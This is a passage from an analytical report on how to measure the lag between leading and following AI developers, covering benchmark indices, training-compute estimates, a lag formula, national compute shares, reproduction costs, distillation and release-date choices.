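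The single score is still more informative than most individual benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60 per cent of the models and checking it on the rest. It accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, against a median of 62 per cent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath accounted for 97 per cent, but on only about ten models. These results support using the index for broad comparisons, but a four-month lag on the ECI could still combine a one-month lag in coding with an eight-month lag in mathematics. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which partly address this problem.

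Uneven skills distort the lag most when one side is systematically better at the tests in the index. For example, the first of Epoch AI's two reasons why its May estimate may be too low is that developers of open-weight models may tune them harder for public benchmarks. At 14 points a year, each month of lag corresponds to about 1.2 points. If such tuning raised the best open model's score by 3 points, an illustrative guess, the measured lag would be more than two and a half months too short.

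Epoch AI's second reason is that the index misses any stronger models that the closed laboratories hold back. Missing open-weight models have the opposite effect. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked too large because several recent open models did not yet have enough scores. Later scores supported this. The best open model in the October table was 10 points behind GPT-5. By the September 2026 edition, two open models released before October 2025, one from Alibaba and one from DeepSeek, had scores of about 145, and the gap for October 2025 had shrunk to about 5 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no ECI score in the May 2026 table, but it later scored 149.2, below Kimi K2.6, so Kimi K2.6 would still have been the best open model.

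## Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Analysts can use it to compare developers without benchmark scores. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so a difference in compute might indicate a lead. But closed laboratories rarely publish the figure, and outsiders have to estimate it.

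### Estimating undisclosed compute

The preferred method in Epoch AI's *Estimation* is to count operations. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to calculate the model's output and four to calculate how the parameters should change. Training compute is therefore about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens processed, including repeats.

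Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count toward training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 6 × 22 billion parameters × 36 trillion tokens. Using all 235 billion parameters would give a figure almost 11 times too high.

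When the number of parameters or tokens is unknown, an analyst can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large training runs, because chips are idle while data moves from memory or between chips. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one version of its ImageGPT model, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. That gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and 1.35 × 10^22 at 50 per cent. Actual utilisation figures are scarce, and Epoch AI had them for only 22 models when it studied the growth of training compute.

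If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the scores of the model in question. Such an estimate can't be used to check a lag based on benchmarks, because it comes from the same scores. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how benchmarks relate to compute.

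Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they could be, using 90 per cent intervals. A "confident" estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 3, a "likely" one by a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. The grade reflects the least certain of three figures (compute, parameters and data size), so the compute figure may be more certain than the grade indicates. Grading also involves judgement. *Estimation* gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, but Epoch AI grades it as likely in its May 2026 table.

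Training compute estimates are most uncertain for the leading models, from which a lead is measured. Developers of open-weight models often publish parameter and token counts, whereas the May table has only a speculative figure for GPT-5 and none for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5.

### Effective compute

Better training methods can produce the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute, which accounts for this, is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. If algorithms are three times as efficient as they were in the base year, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

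In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how quickly efficiency improves. They took a known formula for how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as parameters and training data increase, and multiplied both quantities by factors that grow exponentially over time. They then fitted the growth rates to the models' results. Algorithmic progress alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year (range 1.8 to 6.3), often rounded to 3.

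By extrapolation, algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 was equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. According to the paper, its data contain no direct observation of even a 10,000-fold efficiency gain.

The December 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues uses the capability scores behind the ECI instead of errors in predicting text. It assumes that capability equals *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*, where *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. The calculation has two steps:

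1. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Models in one generation share the same algorithms and data, so differences in their scores should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168.
2. They used this *k* to calculate *b* for other models, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much.

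The central estimate is an efficiency gain of about 6 times a year, but the range runs from 1 to 50, mostly because *k* is so uncertain. The first two Llama generations give estimates of 5 and 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9. The 2025 figures may be higher than the 2024 one partly because benchmark scores also reflect improvements made after the main phase of training, which the 2024 study left out.

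Both estimates assume that an efficiency gain is equally large for small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this in detail. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes the assumption, based on training experiments. At the performance level of a very small run, about 10^15 FLOP, all the tested innovations together made training only 7.9 times more efficient than with LSTMs, an older type of network. At the scale of 2023's large runs, the gains were much bigger, and 72 per cent of them (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between parameters and data. If this is right, progress comes in rare jumps, and a yearly average is a poor guide to how much a follower loses by being six months late.

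### Two models with nearly equal scores

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, less than seven months later. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table they have almost the same ECI score, 147.4 for Grok 4 and 148.2 for Kimi K2.5. But their estimated training compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, a ratio of about 86.

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the training compute of the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. At that rate, an 86-fold increase takes just over three years, but the two releases were seven months apart. Better algorithms cannot account for the difference. Even if algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 6 a year, it would have improved only 2.7-fold between the releases. To account for the full 86-fold increase, it would have had to improve by a factor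 of about 3,000 a year.

The estimates could be badly wrong. Grok 4's is rated "speculative" and Kimi K2.5's "likely". If their errors are independent, the 90 per cent interval for the ratio between the two runs from about 1.4 to more than 5,000.

Grok 4 also seems to have used compute unusually inefficiently. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 2.6 points higher with about an eighth of the compute, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3, whose compute estimates are both rated likely, show the same pattern. In Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 3 points higher with less than a tenth of the compute, and Anthropic released it only a week after xAI announced Grok 3. A compute ratio would have put Anthropic well behind xAI.

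### An illustrative lag formula

A simple model shows what a compute ratio would mean if effective compute alone determined capability. Suppose that:

- the follower always has 1/*k* of the leader's training compute (this *k* has nothing to do with the one in Ho and colleagues' equation);
- the follower gets each new algorithm *d* years after the leader;
- both developers' compute grows at a logarithmic rate of *c* a year, and the efficiency of algorithms grows at *a*.

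The logarithm of the leader's effective compute then rises by *c* + *a* each year. On any given day the follower is behind by ln *k* because of its smaller compute and by *a* × *d* because of its older algorithms. Dividing the total shortfall by the yearly rise gives the lag in years:

lag = (ln *k* + *a* × *d*) / (*c* + *a*)

If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, then *c* = ln 5 = 1.61 and *a* = ln 3 = 1.10. For a follower with a tenth of the compute and algorithms six months old, the lag is (2.30 + 0.55) / 2.71 = 1.05 years, or 12.6 months. The table shows the lag for different values of *k* and *d* at the same growth rates.

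| Leader's compute relative to follower's | No delay in algorithms | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 0 months | 2.4 months | 4.9 months |
| 3 times | 4.9 months | 7.3 months | 9.7 months |
| 10 times | 10.2 months | 12.6 months | 15.1 months |
| 86 times | 19.7 months | 22.2 months | 24.6 months |

A delay in algorithms adds less than its own length to the lag, because the follower's compute keeps growing in the meantime. The lag is also not very sensitive to the assumed speed of algorithmic progress. In the 12.6-month case, raising the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 6 shortens the lag to 11.3 months, and extreme factors of 1 and 50 give 17.2 and 9.3 months. Sales of AI computing power have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate from a factor of 5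 a year, the same tenfold ratio would mean a lag of 17 months.

The formula predicts much longer lags than benchmarks show. If the speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, GPT-5 used roughly ten times as much as the best Chinese open-weight models of the following months. With *k* = 10, the formula gives Epoch AI's average open-weight lag of four months only if the follower's algorithms are 15 months ahead of the leader's.

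Some Chinese laboratories may well be more efficient than their American rivals, but the model also leaves out several things that matter:

- Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, comes after the main phase of training. The 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress excludes it, and Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately where it can. A follower can gain a lot from a new method of this kind without a larger main training run. Ho and colleagues think that reasoning models probably caused the faster rise in frontier scores after September 2024.
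- A model can score higher if it spends more compute on each answer. Training compute does not include this. Epoch AI's table gives GPT-5 the same training compute and the same ECI score at medium and high reasoning effort, although the two settings use different amounts of compute per answer.
- Better data can replace compute. The 2024 study could not separate improvements in data from improvements in algorithms, and a follower may have better or worse data than its position in either would suggest.
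- Through distillation, a follower can train on the outputs of a stronger model and so benefit from the leader's compute. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their estimate for this reason.

The formula assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, which probably makes it underestimate followers' lags. If new algorithms help large runs most, a follower with a tenth of the compute gains less from the same algorithm, and its lag should be longer than the formula predicts. But the lags measured on benchmarks are shorter than predicted, so the formula's other omissions must outweigh this one, unless the compute estimates are wrong.

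### American and Chinese compute

Estimates of national compute differ in what they count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in a 2025 sample of large AI clusters and China had 15 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counted chips by owner instead. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the top American cloud companies.

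The 5 per cent figure excludes smuggled chips and anything that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI separately estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3 per cent of the world total and would be roughly a third of China's compute. Adding it to the chips that Chinese companies bought legally brings China's share to about 8 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a similar estimate from October 2026, based on customs records and China's own chip production, that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States.

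ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls China's total compute an unanswered question and approaches it in two ways. It counts every chip that China could have obtained, then works out how much compute Chinese models would need for training and use.

If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, China had about 2 million in total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the same date of 1.74 million for OpenAI alone, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, which is a lead of less than two months under the lag formula if their algorithms are equally good. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, as OpenAI's 90 per cent interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million and Anthropic's from 0.84 to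 1.72 million.

### One training run and everything else

These totals cover far more than training runs. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development. Epoch AI found that only a minority of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. The same was true of MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they sold shares to the public.

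The developer with the most compute does not necessarily carry out the largest training run. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, had about a third of OpenAI's compute in December 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run was almost eight times as large as GPT-5's.

A single training run can take up only a small part of a large fleet's capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, 7 per cent as many as SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a site of Horinger's size could perform 2.8 × 10^24 operations a day, enough to repeat Kimi K2.5's estimated training run in about two days and Grok 4's in about six months. Huawei's chips may fall short of their rated speed, and no company would give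 a whole site to one run without interruptions, but even if the site were ten times slower than this estimate, Kimi K2.5's run would take about three weeks.

A chip shortage does little to stop a Chinese company from training a model like Kimi K2.5. It is a bigger obstacle to training runs as large as Grok 4's, to the experiments before a run, and to serving users afterwards. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

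Counting operations can also misstate the capacity to serve users, which depends on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Compute as an early sign of future lags

Chips have to be in place before anyone can train a model on them, so a change in compute could be an early sign of a change in the lag. Analysts can track chips through customs records and satellite images, and tuning a model for a test does not affect either source. Compute has also contributed more than algorithms to past progress. The 2024 study attributes 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in language models to larger models and datasets, and the rest to better algorithms.

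Forecasts of Chinese chip production suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. It expects memory to be the main constraint at first, and the performance of each chip to be a growing one by 2028. Chip exports to China could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, sold to China in 2026, would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It expected such sales to help Chinese laboratories close the gap.

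So far, however, compute has been a poor guide to the lag. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the top score for a Chinese open-weight model in Epoch AI's table rose from 142.2 (an updated DeepSeek R1) to 148.2 (Kimi K2.5). This 6-point gain nearly matched the frontier's 7, although estimated training compute rose only from 4 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, far less than a compute gap of tenfold or more would suggest. Epoch AI also says that the Chinese share of the world's AI chips has fallen over time, but Epoch's estimates of the open-weight lag have barely changed.

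It may be too early to see the effect. Suppose the leader's compute grows 5 times a year and the follower's only 3 times, with efficiency tripling yearly for both. The formula then predicts that the lag will grow by about 2.3 months each year. The treatment of near-ties alone changes Epoch AI's open-weight estimate by two months, so an analyst would need several years of consistent measurements to be sure the lag was growing at that rate.

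## The cost of reproducing a frontier capability

Compute is a poor guide to the lag, partly because a follower may need far less of it than the leader did to reach the same level. The cost of matching an earlier level also keeps falling, but this does not show that followers are catching up. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, is best known for its low reported training cost, yet it marks the widest gap between open and closed models in yaroslavvb's record.

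### Reproductions of GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, traces which developers matched it over the next two and a half years. How long they took depends on what counts as a match.

| Event | Date | Time since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind finishes Gopher, a better model | December 2020 | 7 months |
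| DeepMind publishes its paper on Gopher | December 2021 | 19 months |
| Meta offers OPT-175B, a roughly equal model, to approved researchers | May 2022 | 23 months |
| Still no clearly better model that anyone can download at once | November 2022 | over 29 months |

Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published about nine months earlier, and that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for about four months. Both developers seemed to delay partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model.

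OPT-175B was the only deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3 that succeeded, and it did so narrowly. Its average accuracy on 14 benchmarks was about 2 per cent lower than GPT-3's, which was the largest gap Cottier allowed for a model to count as equal. He calls that limit somewhat arbitrary. With a limit of 1 per cent, OPT-175B would have counted as a failure and the lag would have been longer than 23 months.

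EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to copy GPT-3, but its GPT-NeoX-20B, announced in February 2022, performed worse. The model had 20 billion parameters and used about a third of GPT-3's training compute. BLOOM, from a collaboration started by the company Hugging Face, was similar to GPT-3 but not a copy. French state agencies paid for its compute. Anyone could download BLOOM, whereas Meta had to approve each request for OPT-175B.

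Cottier estimates the compute cost of GPT-3's final training run at $12 million, with a 90 per cent interval of $5 million to $33 million, and that of OPT-175B's at $1.7 million. The estimates rise to $49 million and $6 million when experiments and failed runs are included. Meta's *OPT* (2022) reports a similar ratio for carbon footprint, with OPT-175B's at one seventh of GPT-3's.

A sevenfold fall in two years is about 2.7-fold a year. Much of the fall came from hardware, because the Nvidia A100 chips that Meta used can be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's older V100s. A better way to balance parameters and training data would have cut the compute by another factor of three, but DeepMind published it in March 2022, which was probably too late for Meta.

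For most would-be followers, the main obstacle was access to compute, followed by expertise. Cottier estimates that a typical project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. More money could partly make up for less expertise. He thinks only the top three to seven laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3 with $2 million for compute, but about four people with two years' combined experience of training large models could have done it with $10 million. Many of his estimates are rough, with ranges that often span a factor of ten.

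DeepMind and Google already had the compute, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably models improve with size, until OpenAI published its GPT-3 results. DeepMind then took seven months to produce a better model, and Google took about 18. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had not published, another six months would have passed before anyone else made the same discovery.

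### From cheaper copies to shorter lags

The argument that falling costs shorten the lag has three steps:

1. Once a leader has reached a level of capability, the cost of reaching it again falls every year.
2. Cost is what holds a follower back, so the follower reaches the level when the cost has fallen to what it can afford.
3. The follower therefore reaches each new level after a shorter wait than the last.

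The conclusion does not follow from the first two steps, because the leader advances in the meantime. Suppose a leader spends $100 million to reach level A, a follower can afford $10 million, and the cost of reaching any level falls tenfold a year. The follower reaches A after 12 months. By then the leader has spent $300 million to reach level B. If the follower's budget has also tripled, the follower reaches B after another 12 months. If its budget is still $10 million, the cost of B must fall 30-fold, which takes almost 18 months.

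Every capability in this example gets ten times cheaper each year, yet the lag stays the same or grows. The lag shrinks only if the follower's budget grows faster than the leader's or costs start to fall more than tenfold a year.

Cost is not always the obstacle. Cheaper chips would not have helped DeepMind or Google see the value of GPT-3 sooner. Training also takes time. Epoch AI points out that a follower who knew all of a new model's methods on its release day would still have to train its own model, which might take three months, while the leader pulled further ahead.

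Estimates of falling cost also measure different things. The cost of training a model that matches an older one matters to rival developers, while the cost of running it, or the price a provider charges for it, matters mostly to users.

### Frontier performance on a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long frontier performance took to become available on a single gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, another test of knowledge and reasoning. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences.

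A model has to fit in the graphics card's memory. Epoch AI assumed that users would compress each parameter to about half a byte and set aside some memory for the text being processed. That gave a limit of 28 billion parameters for the older RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. Epoch AI then drew one trend line through the best scores of models below the limit and another through the best scores of all models, and calculated the average distance between them in months.

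The lag at a particular level of performance can be longer than this kind of average. OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Eight months later, the best small model in the data, EXAONE 4.0 32B from the Korean company LG, had reached 74 per cent.

The memory limit also assumes fairly short texts. Reasoning models can write answers averaging 20,000 tokens, which would more than double the memory needed for text. By Epoch AI's formula, the limit for the RTX 5090 would then fall to about 25 billion parameters, too low for EXAONE 4.0 32B. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

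These lags measure how soon people can run a capability at home, which matters for misuse and privacy. They do not show that a small company could have created it. One of the best small models of January 2025 was a version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. The small model could run on a gaming card, but DeepSeek had to build R1 before it could train the small model.

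### Catch-up efficiency

Estimates of frontier algorithmic progress ask how much better methods help the leader. Catch-up efficiency instead measures how quickly the training compute needed for an existing level falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using models from 2023 to 2025. The calculation has three steps:

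1. At each of several score levels on the Intelligence Index, find the models that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model.
2. Fit a line through the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. Its slope is the yearly fall in compute at that level.
3. Combine the slopes. The median is a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gives 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60.

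Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, came out about 7.5 months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher and used about a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction in training compute per year. But the newer model cost more to run, because it wrote much longer answers.

The slopes range from twofold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another. In the comments on MIRI's full post, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers were widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Measuring from an inefficient first model exaggerates later progress. When MIRI's author repeated the calculation without those two models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah then withdrew his claim that the result depended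 on them.

Shah still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so widely. He also thought it overstated catch-up efficiency, since developers tune newer models more heavily for benchmarks and reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. But he agreed that the often quoted threefold yearly gain was too low for catch-up. MIRI's author settled on a 20-fold yearly gain after allowing for other evidence, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

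Meta took 23 months to match GPT-3 and about 16 months to match GPT-4, with Llama 3.1. If Meta made up for inefficient algorithms with extra compute, as Shah's description of Llama 3.1 405B suggests, its lag may have shrunk because it spent more rather than because training had become cheaper.

Faster catch-up could explain why measured lags are shorter than the compute gap suggests. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no delay in algorithms, the lag formula in the previous section gives 10.2 months if efficiency triples each year. With MIRI's 16-fold and 60-fold annual rates, the formula gives 6.3 and 4.8 months, which are much closer to the lags measured on benchmarks.

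The agreement between the short lag and the high catch-up rate is partly circular. If a follower matches the leader after six months with a tenth of the compute, that pair of models by itself implies a catch-up rate of 100-fold a year. The short lag is part of the evidence for the high rate, so the rate cannot independently confirm the lag. Even with a very high rate, the lag does not change over time if the rate stays constant and the leader's and follower's compute grow at the same pace.

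### The price of a fixed score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what users would pay to run each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it needed by the lowest price any provider charged per token. Among models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and late 2025.

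Earlier estimates of how fast prices fall ranged from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, but they used the price per token. Newer models often write far more tokens to answer the same question, so the price of a finished task falls more slowly. The rate also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell about 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. For SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, there were so few data that the results are consistent with no fall.

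Competition may also lead providers to cut prices. To separate this effect from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can host these models, so their prices should be close to the cost of running them. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed the remaining threefold yearly gain to better algorithms.

In the full data, prices dropped suddenly among models scoring 40 to 60 per cent on GPQA Diamond, with no matching drop among open-weight models. The researchers suspect that competition caused the drop. If so, lower prices can be a result of followers catching up, not only a cause of it.

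The total cost of running a benchmark rose on GPQA Diamond and stayed roughly flat on average on SWE-bench Verified, where it reached thousands of dollars for some models. Newer models are larger and reason for longer, which offset the savings. Customers pay much less each year if they are content with last year's performance, but not if they always want the best model.

Earlier capability levels were becoming cheaper to reproduce, but Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of the average lag between open-weight models and the frontier was no shorter than its October 2025 estimate.

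### Distillation

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data, more than new algorithms, may explain most of the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. One way to get such data is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Strictly, the term means training on the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible output, but developers distilling closed models can generally use only the finished text.

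Transferring abilities from one model to another can take little text by the standards of AI training. DeepSeek transferred some of R1's abilities to smaller models using 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. The results listed by Epoch AI show that those abilities carried over unevenly.

| Model | MATH | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
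| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model reached 95 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only about 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a harder mathematics test. Anyone who measured the lag on MATH alone would think the model had almost caught up.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At about 10,000 tokens each, these exchanges would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training.

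Outsiders cannot see the account records, but they can look for signs in a model's writing that it was trained on another model's outputs. One method compares the words and phrases that each model overuses. Its results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and notes similar suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. Shared phrases are also weak evidence of how much capability a model gained.

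Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can make up the difference. Inventing better methods is the only approach that could put the smaller developer ahead, but the leader can run more experiments and probably has the best researchers. Copying the leader's methods is easier. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But leaders also copy their followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

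Distillation gives the follower a more one-sided advantage, because the leader has already paid to train the stronger model. From evidence it calls patchy, Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Olmo 3, for instance, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so it could have contributed at most a factor of six.

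The essay also describes limits to distillation. Very small models cannot absorb everything a large one can do, and distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use. Broad reasoning ability usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning as well.

Nobody has properly measured how many months distillation takes off a follower's lag. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold a year, the lag formula implies that a threefold saving for the follower alone would shorten the lag by about five months, and a fivefold saving by about seven. These figures show only that the effect could be large. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar developers with and without access to a stronger model's outputs, but developers often do not disclose whether they distilled a model.

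A follower can start distilling only when it gains access to the stronger model. A leader that keeps its best model in-house, or sells it only to selected customers, therefore delays distillation as well as wider use.

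## Release dates and internal capability

A laboratory can use a model for months before anyone outside can test it, but most published lags run from one public release to another. A single model can carry up to six dates:

- End of training is when the developer stops changing the model's parameters. Some developers instead give the end of pretraining, the long first phase, and go on adjusting the model afterwards.
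- First internal use is when the developer's employees can start working with the model.
- Announcement is when the developer publishes a description of the model or its test results.
- Restricted release is when selected customers or partners get access.
- General release is when any customer can use the model.
- Release of weights is when anyone can download the parameters. Only open-weight models have this date.

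OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into similar stages. The company trains and tests a model in sealed-off environments, then lets employees use it for practical work, then offers it to people outside. The model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. A model can also have several general release dates, because developers do not launch everywhere at once. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers models that reached those markets late or not at all, and attributes nine of these cases mainly to causes other than regulation.

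### Documented delays

| Model | Earlier date | Later date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | Public release, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | Public release, 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Restricted release, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Claude Fable 5 | First internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | General release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |

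OpenAI gives the August date in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and adds that it had been testing and improving the model since then. The model that customers got in March 2023 therefore differed somewhat from the one OpenAI had in August 2022. Versions of the same model can differ noticeably. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores four ECI points lower than the March version, although their error intervals overlap.

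Mythos Preview raises the same difficulty. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, employees received a "first early version" on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. Most of the test results published in April come from the final version. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the model improved between the two versions, so it may be wrong to credit the February version with those scores.

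Mythos Preview also never had a general release, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model. They have the same parameters, but Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards. scaling01 estimates an ECI score of 161 for Mythos Preview and 160 for Fable 5. On that estimate, ordinary customers got roughly the same general capability 105 days after Anthropic's staff did.

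Fable 5 users did not get the same cyber capability as Mythos Preview, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when Fable 5's safeguards detect a cyber task. A single date therefore cannot mark the general release of everything Mythos Preview could do.

### How the choice of date moves a lag

In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, o3 scores 147.3, just below Grok 4, and Kimi K2.5 is the first open-weight model to score higher than o3.

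| Follower | Release date | Lag from o3's announcement | Lag from o3's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 6.6 months | 2.8 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 13.2 months | 9.4 months |

The choice of date adds 3.8 months to each lag, which is enough to more than double Grok 4's. It matters most between close rivals, whose leads may be shorter than the delay before a release.

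Neither date for o3 is clearly right. OpenAI showed in December 2024 that it could build such a model, but Epoch AI tested the version released in April, and the December version may have been weaker or stronger. Using announcement dates for every model would also work poorly. Epoch AI's table lists the November 2024 version of GPT-4o with a publication date of 13 May 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first GPT-4o. An analyst who used that column would credit OpenAI with the November version's score six months early.

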